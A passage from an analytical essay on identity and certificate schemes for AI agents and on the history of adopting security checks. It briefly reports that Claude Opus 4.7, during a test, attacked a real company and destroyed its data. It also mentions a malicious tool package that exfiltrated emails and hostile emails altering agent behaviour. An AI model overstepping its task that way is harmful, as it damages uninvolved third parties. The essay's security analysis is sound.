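Sharif gives two points an hour as a typical rate at which the score falls. An agent that finished work on Friday at 5 p.m. with a score of 80 would reach zero on Sunday at 9 a.m., and the bookkeeper would find it locked out on Monday. An agent doesn't become unreliable over a weekend, so the score seems to measure recent activity as much as trustworthiness.

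Short certificate lifetimes also produce many log entries. Sharif recommends renewing each certificate halfway through its life and logging every new one. A million agents running all day would then add 48 million entries a day. That is nearly ten times as many as were added daily to the logs of website certificates in 2019, when most domain owners could hardly monitor those logs.

The proposal handles lookalike domains well. Organisations exchange their CA certificates in advance through a channel they already trust, and each accepts only agents from organisations on its own list. A petname system has the same strength and the same drawback, which is that each new partner must be added before it can be recognised.

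In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, a long-lived agent has a name based on a domain, such as aip:web:example.com/invoices. The name resolves to a signed document containing the agent's public keys. A temporary agent uses its public key as its name, so nobody has to look the key up.

The supplier can't tell from a key alone whom the temporary agent works for, so the agent also carries a chain of signed permissions. The bookkeeper's system authorises a main agent, which authorises the temporary one. As with SDSI's linked names, the supplier can recognise the temporary agent as "the bookkeeper's agent's helper" without having seen its key before.

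Prakash says that the signature on a domain-based agent's document reveals tampering even if an attacker takes over the domain, but this is true only for a client that remembers the agent's earlier key. The attacker can publish a new document signed with a new key, and a first-time client has no earlier key to compare it with. An agent whose name is itself a key avoids this problem, but its owner can't replace a stolen key without changing the name. Prakash relies mainly on permissions that expire within an hour.

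In tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks of six types. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four types but missed excessive delegation and delegation without a stated purpose. None of the six types involved a correctly identified agent acting on the wrong target.

### Agent cards and tool names

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025 to let agents give one another tasks, helps an agent examine its target. Each A2A agent publishes a card that lists its operator, address and skills, and the operator can sign it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the signature protects the card from alteration but that no outsider confirms its contents. An impostor can therefore sign a card that falsely names the supplier as its operator. To detect this, the caller has to know which key or domain the real supplier uses.

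The MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists servers that offer tools to agents. To publish a server under the name com.example/invoices, a developer must prove control of example.com with a DNS record or a file on the website. For a name that starts with io.github, the developer logs in to the matching GitHub account. If the server comes as a package, the registry also checks that the package contains the same name, so a publisher can't list somebody else's package as its own.

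The email company Postmark had not published postmark-mcp, the package that copied users' emails to an outsider. With these checks, its author could not have registered it under Postmark's domain. The author could still have used a GitHub name that ended in "postmark-mcp", and a user would have had to notice the difference. A domain check also wouldn't detect a genuine publisher who adds malicious code to a later version.

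### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it binds to a key or listing | Who vouches | Log | How cancellation works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS version 2 | A domain, and a declared software version | A public CA, a registration authority and its private CA | Yes | The registration authority revokes the certificates and logs this | April draft, dated to expire on 15 October; working code |
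| DNSid | An agent's domain and the organisation responsible for it | The organisation, with the agent's signature | Required, but no format yet | The status page changes and the organisation logs a permanent revocation | Draft, valid until 31 December |
| Agent PKI | An agent, its permissions, its declared model and a trust score | The operating organisation's CA | Yes | Expiry after an hour, and a revocation list updated every minute | First draft, dated to expire on 10 October |
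| Agent Identity Protocol | A domain-based name, or a key used as a name | The domain's holder, or the agent that delegated the task | No | Permissions expire within an hour; revocation lists are optional | Research design with open-source code |
| Signed A2A card | An agent's description | The publisher | No | The publisher replaces the card | Optional part of a published protocol |
| Web Bot Auth | A web request and its operator's domain | The operator | No | The operator removes the key from its list | IETF drafts; ChatGPT's agent uses it |
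| MCP registry | A tool's listing and a domain or GitHub account | The registry | No append-only log | The publisher or registry withdraws the listing | Open since 2025 |

ANS, DNSid and Agent PKI are Internet-Drafts by individuals. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission doesn't mean the IETF approves of it. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

All of these schemes except the MCP registry were designed mainly to identify agents. But the bookkeeper's agent also acts on websites, bank accounts and software packages, most of which will never have an agent's certificate. To identify websites, the agent would still depend on ordinary certificates and the bookkeeper's own records.

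### When the agent changes overnight

A website's certificate can remain correct when the owner redesigns the site, because it doesn't describe the site's contents. Some of the certificates proposed for agents are meant to describe the agent that holds the key. Courtney and colleagues, for instance, want to protect a customer whose supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model.

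Suppose the supplier registered version 1.5.0 on Monday, and something about the agent changes that night. The table applies the ANS rules.

| Change | Must the supplier register a new version? | Would a caller find out if it didn't? |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a tool to the agent's public description | Yes | Probably, if it had registered a hash of the description |
| It changes the agent's private instructions | Yes | No |
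| Another company that supplies the model updates it | Yes, if the supplier knows | No |
| A hostile email alters the agent's behaviour | No | No |

Monitors in the ANS design compare an agent's DNS records and public description with the log, but they can't inspect the model or its instructions. Courtney and colleagues state that the system proves which version an operator *declared* and when. Elsewhere they write that the certificate binds "a specific code version" to a domain, which is too strong, since the registration authority doesn't inspect the code. A dishonest supplier can change the code, model and instructions while keeping the version number 1.5.0.

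Sharif's certificates name the model, but Sharif acknowledges that an operator can easily falsify the name if nobody else checks it. Sharif proposes that the CA verify the model by technical means, such as recognising it from its answers. The certificates' one-hour lifetime limits how long an outdated description stays in use, but it doesn't stop an operator from renewing a false one.

Honest operators would also struggle with the workload. The ANS draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for each registration authority. GoDaddy expects a billion agents. If each agent changed once a week and had to be registered again, about 6,000 registration authorities would have to work at that rate nonstop.

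Special hardware could give stronger evidence. A protected processor can measure what it has loaded and sign the result:

identity = Hash(model ‖ instructions ‖ tools)

Any change to these parts gives a different hash, so a caller could tell whether the agent was the same as yesterday, or the same one an auditor had examined. The hash wouldn't show whether the instructions were good. If it also covered the agent's notes, it would change after almost every conversation. If it left them out, a hostile email saved in the notes could change the agent's behaviour without changing the hash. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar proposal that invalidates an agent's identity when its model changes, and ANS lists hardware evidence as future work.

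An ordinary certificate can therefore identify who answers for an agent, but it can't guarantee how the agent will behave after a model change. The same party can remain responsible through such changes, just as a company remains liable for its invoices when it hires a new clerk. For the bookkeeper's payment, the supplier's legal identity and account number matter more than the model that wrote the invoice. The model matters more if the bookkeeper relies on the other agent's judgement, for example to check a tax calculation.

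### Which agent, and whose?

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "agent": a trained model, a particular configuration of it, a running process, and delegated authority. One configuration can run as thousands of processes, each acting for a different customer, so a certificate for the configuration won't show which customer authorised a payment.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story about a home internet connection. An agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with several other models to improve the connection, and some combination of them ends up using a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI as a lasting actor with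 its own goals.

Current certificates can support thin identity if somebody has verified the human or organisation behind the domain. They can't provide thick identity, because copies of an agent can share a key and one agent can use several keys. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that signs its actions with a digital certificate. The certificate would still identify the company, and the AIs inside it may change.

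Identifying agents also puts the privacy of the people who use them at risk. Flanagan (2026) discussed this risk in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* on 1 December, after the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. A website that sees someone's agent may learn the person's purpose as well as their movements. Flanagan's example is a person who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent showed the same identifier to the airline, a clinic and a recruiter, those businesses could combine what they know about the person.

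Under DNSid, an agent can use a domain with a meaningless name, whose owner might be identifiable only through a registrar or a court. This hides the person's name, but businesses can still recognise the same agent on every visit. Using separate domains for separate purposes would help, but would cost more. Checking a certificate can also leak information. Each time a business consults a DNSid status page, the page's operator may learn where the agent is being used, much as OCSP checks could show certificate authorities which websites people visited. ANS can avoid this if the agent supplies a copy of its log proof.

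Web Bot Auth can reveal less, because an operator can use the same keys for all its customers. The signature would show the airline that the visitor was ChatGPT's agent, but not which customer had sent it. In Prakash's protocol, a temporary agent can have a new key for each task, but its chain of permissions still begins with the identity of whoever authorised the work.

Flanagan suggests first deciding why a service needs to identify an agent, and notes that it may not need to. A shop can verify that an agent has permission to spend $200 without learning whose money it is. An auditor investigating fraud needs to find the responsible person, but the shop could keep a sealed reference for that purpose instead of a public name.

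The objection applies mainly to proving the caller's identity. A visitor can check a website's certificate without giving a name, so an agent can verify most of its targets without telling them anything about its principal.

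## Why some checks spread and others did not

A supplier that registers its invoicing agent gains little until its customers' agents check registrations. The developers of those customers' agents have little reason to add the check until many suppliers have registered. Earlier identity checks had the same problem. HTTPS overcame it and now protects nearly every page people load, while most domain names still have no DNSSEC signatures.

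### The first user's problem

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, put the problem into a model. User *i* pays a fixed cost *c*ᵢ to adopt a security technology and gets a benefit *b*ᵢ(*A*), which depends on the set *A* of users who have adopted it. The benefit never falls when others join. A user adopts once

bᵢ(A) > cᵢ

At the start this may be false for every user, even if all of them would gain by adopting together.

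Suppose all users are alike. Each gets a private benefit of 1 from adopting, plus a shared benefit of 10 times *x*, the share of users who have adopted, and pays a cost of 4:

net benefit = 1 + 10x − 4

The first user loses 3. At 10% adoption a newcomer still loses 2, and at 30% breaks even. Above 30% each newcomer gains, so adoption sustains itself, and once everyone has joined, each user gains 7. If the cost recurs every year, a scheme that stops at 20% will probably shrink again.

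Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get past this tipping point. The table applies them to the example.

| Approach | Change in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | A fine of 4 for anyone who doesn't adopt | The first user comes out 1 ahead |
| Partial mandate | A rule that makes 31% of users adopt | The rest follow |
| Bundling | An extra feature worth 4 to each adopter | The first user comes out 1 ahead |
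| Adoption inside one group | An organisation with 35% of users adopts | Its users gain 0.5 each, and the rest follow |
| Coordination | Several groups with 35% between them adopt together | The same |
| Subsidy | The cost falls from 4 to 0.5 | The first user comes out 0.5 ahead |

The 30% tipping point depends heavily on the formula's assumption that the shared benefit grows in a straight line with adoption. Ozment and Schechter preferred a logarithmic curve, on which the first adopters add far more value than later ones. If the shared benefit follows such a curve and still reaches 10 at full adoption, the tipping point in this example falls below 0.1%. Nobody knows the curve for a new check, so the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a threshold. Users also differ in how much they gain, and adoption can stall once everyone with a lot to gain has joined.

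Identity checks have a further difficulty. If the bookkeeper's agent accepts suppliers that present no proof, an impostor can simply present none. If it refuses them, it can't deal with honest suppliers that haven't adopted the scheme. Say that refusing them costs 5 times their share of all users. Adoption then pays only if

1 + 10x > 4 + 5(1 − x)

which moves the tipping point from 30% to 53%. A client can avoid this cost if it has a secure way to find out who has adopted. An SSH client remembers which servers have shown it a key, and a browser remembers which sites have sent an HSTS instruction.

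### SSH paid off inside one organisation

SSH hardly needed a critical mass of users to spread. Rosasco and Larochelle (2003) observed in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* that most people had accounts on only a few remote machines, and many had just one. They cared whether those machines ran SSH, but how many others did made little difference to them. An administrator could install the program at both ends and get nearly all the benefit at once. Administrators also had a strong motive, because an intruder with one stolen password could often take over a machine that many people shared.

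SSH did everything telnet did and was more convenient, because it automatically displayed the windows of remote programs on the user's own screen. It had about 20,000 users by the end of 1995 and an estimated two million five years later.

Secure file transfer spread much less widely, although some of the tools came with SSH itself. In 2003 the unencrypted protocol, FTP, was still in wide use. The secure alternatives were often incompatible with one another and offered no appealing new features. A stolen FTP password also tended to harm only its owner, so administrators had less reason to act. The two cases differed in several ways, and comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

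### HTTPS became cheap, then hard to avoid

The first push for HTTPS came from Visa and Mastercard, which required online merchants to use it. This partial mandate covered shops and banks, but other sites didn't follow. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter put the number of server certificates at under 300,000, when .com alone had 40 million names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and someone had to install it.

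Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed most of the work of getting one. It issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, and by late 2025 often ten million a day, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs it. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) reports that 60.7% of all websites used it on 11 January 2026.

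Browser makers, meanwhile, put sites that stayed with HTTP at a disadvantage. They supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections. In 2016, Chrome stopped giving a user's location to unencrypted pages. Chrome began to label HTTP pages that asked for passwords "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all HTTP pages in July 2018.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome's page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, uses Firefox data and reports a lower share, which rose from under 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), also from ISRG, gives a starting point of 39%. All these sources report a large rise, but they can't show how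 much of it came from free certificates and how much from browser pressure, because both began at about the same time.

Chrome started interrupting people about HTTP only after HTTP had become rare. In 2015, the warning it uses now would have interrupted them constantly. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users by default for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the old label appeared only after the user's data was already exposed. In an earlier trial of the new warning, the median user saw it less than once a week, and 95% of users saw it fewer than three times a week. Chrome limits these warnings by not repeating them for sites a person visits regularly.

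Some of the remaining HTTP traffic will be hard to remove. Many companies use addresses such as 192.168.0.1 for machines on their internal networks. Thousands of networks use the same address for different machines, so no CA can establish who owns it. An agent that works inside a company will often encounter such machines.

### DNSSEC needs two parties to act

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner has signed the domain and something on the user's side checks the signature. According to figures for 2025 from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, relayed by CircleID, about 36% of users' queries went through a resolver that checks signatures, but only 7% of domains were properly signed. If the two are independent, a random user's lookup of a random domain has about a 2.5% chance of being protected.

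Popular names are signed more often. In September 2026, 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed domains and about 10.07% asked for DNSSEC data, according to Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). If the two were unrelated, about 1% of queries would meet both conditions, but only 0.54% were protected all the way to the client.

The organisations that must do the work often gain little from it. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needs, and a DNS engineer's view that it brought registries no obvious immediate benefit. Internet providers that check signatures also risk being blamed for other people's mistakes. If a website's owner makes a signing error, the site stops working for the provider's customers but still works for customers of a competitor that doesn't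 check, and the customers who lose access will probably blame their provider. APNIC (2025), which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, listed providers in Norway and South Africa among those turning the check off.

DNSSEC also lacks a worldwide equivalent of Let's Encrypt. Several country registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and Czechia, now update the hashes of their customers' keys automatically. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), registries for generic domains such as .com need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, to do this. This restriction matters because .com has 159.4 million names, or 42% of the world's total.

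DANE depends on DNSSEC, so it has the same problems. It is hardly used on the web because the major browsers don't check it. Mail servers use it more. A long-running survey by the engineer Viktor Dukhovni found DANE records for roughly four million email domains by early 2024, or about 1% of all domains. A few hosting companies had set up most of them for their customers.

### Email senders moved when Gmail and Yahoo insisted

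Email has three related checks. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. With DMARC, the owner publishes a policy for handling messages that fail both checks or pass only for another domain. All three existed by 2012, but receivers couldn't safely reject unauthenticated mail while so many honest senders still sent it. This is the extra cost in Ozment and Schechter's model.

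In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that, from February 2024, bulk senders would have to authenticate their email with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google applied the rule to anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. It later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025.

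The joint timing probably helped. If Yahoo alone had rejected a shop's receipts, Yahoo users might have moved to Gmail. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, notes that competitors hesitate to make changes that could break things for some users, because those users may leave. A coordinator can reduce this fear by getting rivals to change together, as the Internet Society did in 2012 for a new version of the internet's addressing system.

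### How well do the usual explanations fit?

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) compares eight cases for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the internet's standards body. It concludes that a new protocol succeeds mainly by meeting a real need and by being useful to early adopters before the rest of the internet supports it. It also helps if the people who do the work of adopting the protocol are the ones who benefit. Free code and open specifications matter when competing designs are otherwise similar, while technical quality has little effect on initial success.

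| Check | Did early adopters benefit on their own? | Did those who did the work benefit? | Who could insist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | Yes | Yes | An organisation's administrators |
| HTTPS | Partly, because browsers already supported it | At first mainly shops and banks | Card networks, then browser makers |
| DNSSEC | Very little | Often not | Registries and ICANN, which mostly didn't |
| DANE on the web | No, because browsers ignored it | No | Browser makers, which didn't |
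| Email authentication | A little | Partly | Large mailbox providers |

The first two columns fit the outcomes fairly well. DNSSEC has open specifications and free software but hasn't been widely adopted, so openness clearly isn't enough. DANE suggests that technical quality isn't enough either, since it removes the need to trust every CA and still failed on the web.

But Thaler and Aboba chose cases whose outcomes they already knew, which makes it easy to find factors that fit. They also count government incentives and penalties as ways to make adoption worthwhile. If a mandate counts as a benefit, almost any success can confirm the rule that benefits must exceed costs. The rule is more useful if we can use it to predict which checks for agents will spread.

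### Checks that block tasks will get switched off

Programmers disabled certificate checks to get past errors, some internet providers stopped checking DNSSEC, and browser makers withdrew key pinning after it locked legitimate visitors out of websites. Developers of agents will also be tempted to disable a check whenever it stops a paying customer's task.

Chrome's experience is the best reason to doubt this prediction, because it shows that a blocking check can stay in use if it rarely blocks anything legitimate. But Chrome's method may not carry over to agents. Thompson and colleagues report that about 2% of page loads from public sites on Windows still used HTTP in 2025. At that rate, an agent that loads 1,000 public pages a day would encounter about 20 insecure ones. It would also visit many sites for the first time, so suppressing repeat warnings would help less than it does for a person.

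Developers can reduce interruptions by using strict checks only for payments and other consequential actions. A strict check is much more likely to stay enabled if it covers 50 suppliers' payment pages than if it covers the whole web.

### A few gatekeepers will decide

In the 1990s many people expected governments to control certificates. Mueller (2026) recounts in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* that a 1995 Utah law made a state agency the root CA and had it license private CAs. Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia passed laws based on Utah's. These laws had little effect, and browser makers came to decide which CAs to trust. Google used that power again on 3 December with its deadline for certificates that depend on P-256 keys.

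Governments can mandate some checks. A European law adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers under government supervision. But for agents, governments have mostly been studying the problem. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST, whose standards are usually voluntary for companies, started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on a project about their identity and authorisation. In August the US intelligence community's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, said the government still had no unified identity system for agents across its agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the autumn.

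The most likely gatekeepers are payment networks, AI companies and the large platforms that agents visit. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which gives registered agents restricted payment credentials. That October Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants recognise signed requests from approved agents. As with their old HTTPS rule, the card networks can attach conditions to something merchants want. But like most agent schemes, these two mainly identify the agent making the request.

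A gatekeeper also has to recognize the agent. Loosemore points out that some agents sign their requests, while others work through the customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer. These other agents can type a card number into an ordinary checkout page without joining any scheme. Gmail could reject unsigned messages because every message to a Gmail user passed through its servers, but no company is in that position for agents.

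### Those who pay for the check are often not those harmed

During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional one, and the real company lost data. The testers could have prevented this, but they would have had to pay for it themselves. Suppose a check costs a developer $10,000 a year and prevents one incident every ten years, which would cost a stranger $1 million and the developer $50,000. On average, the check saves strangers $100,000 a year but saves the developer only $5,000, so the developer loses $5,000 a year by adding it.

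This differs from the first user's problem, because the developer would lose the same amount even if every competitor added the check. Coordination among developers wouldn't change that unless customers, courts or regulators made them bear more of the victims' losses. Ozment and Schechter note that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but this is difficult when the gains are spread over many people, and here the potential victims don't know they are the ones who would gain.

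The prediction could be wrong if developers are liable for losses. If the developer had to pay a tenth of the stranger's loss, the check would save the developer $15,000 a year and be worth adding. Bad publicity can have a similar effect, at least on a large AI company named in the reports.

The prediction does fit payments, which took an early lead. Card networks already have rules about who bears the cost of fraud, so merchants and banks have money at stake. Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a sign that signed instructions, restricted payment credentials and good records could be combined, but doesn't know whether the approach will work in areas such as benefits, health and housing.

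### Competing registries will delay each other

Suppose 40% of users in the earlier example are willing to adopt a scheme for identifying agents. If they all choose the same one, it passes the 30% tipping point. If they split equally between two incompatible schemes, each has 20%, and joining either brings a benefit of 3 at a cost of 4. Many will wait to see which scheme wins. Thaler describes waiting as the natural incentive when benefits depend on others. The incompatible tools for secure file transfer are a precedent.

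At the end of 2026 a supplier can choose among ANS, DNSid, signed agent cards and several other schemes. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) warns of a patchwork of proprietary protocols that would leave each company's agents working best with its preferred partners. Sine, a GoDaddy executive, naturally proposes ANS as the common standard. The warning is sensible, but another open standard can also add to the patchwork.

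Dozens of CAs compete to sell website certificates, but this didn't delay HTTPS, because every browser reads the same certificate format. Most of the agent schemes already use domain names, and several test control of a domain in the same way. If their designers agreed on a common format for the results, a supplier could register once and any agent could check it.

There is still little evidence of use. A launch or a draft shows that a scheme is available, but not how many agents check it before acting. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, which is real use by a large company, but the signature again identifies the caller, not the party the agent is acting on. Demand may also be small so far. Loosemore cites a 4,700% annual rise in visits to American shops from AI services in July 2025, but it started from a tiny base and mostly reflected people doing research, not agents making purchases.

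### The cheapest acceptable proof will win

Most websites settled for domain validation, because browsers accepted it and few visitors noticed the company name in an extended-validation certificate. Email followed the same pattern. Google requires bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy, but lets them ask receivers to take no action against messages that fail the check, including forgeries.

Agent schemes give developers similar choices. A client reaches the Bronze tier of ANS with little more than an ordinary certificate check, and A2A makes signatures on agent cards optional. If customers' agents accept Bronze, most suppliers will have no commercial reason to support Gold. Thaler also notes that when a strong and a weak protocol coexist, an attacker can choose the weak one. If an agent accepts Bronze from unfamiliar suppliers, an impostor will therefore avoid the Gold check.

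Software may break the pattern, because a payment gateway can check a registration number on every transaction with almost no extra work. A large buyer could also refuse to pay suppliers whose certificates lack that number. Suppliers would then have a reason to buy the better proof, whereas website owners seldom had a reason to do so.

### Will central updates make agents faster?

A few AI companies run many of the most widely used agents, and each can change its software for all customers at once. Agents might therefore adopt new checks much faster than websites adopted HTTPS, which site owners had to do one by one. Chrome's history partly supports this. Google turned on the HTTP warning for everyone by default, and it blocked eMudhra's weak keys the evening it received the report.

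DNSSEC shows that central control can spread a check without spreading the records it needs. A large resolver operator can start checking signatures for millions of people with one decision, and about 36% of queries are now checked. Each domain must be signed separately, and only 7% are. An AI company could quickly make all its agents look for ANS registrations, but they would find few suppliers' agents registered. Many other agents run in containers and company systems that no AI company updates. Central control also makes it easy for a company to remove a check from all its agents at once if customers complain.

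Central updates therefore help most with checks that need nothing new from the other side. An AI company can make its agents stop on certificate errors, reject unlogged certificates, save keys and enforce a list of permitted targets without waiting for anyone else. In the model's terms, these checks, like SSH, have a large private benefit and hardly any shared benefit. The bookkeeper's payment gateway can compare every payee with the supplier records even if no supplier ever registers an agent.
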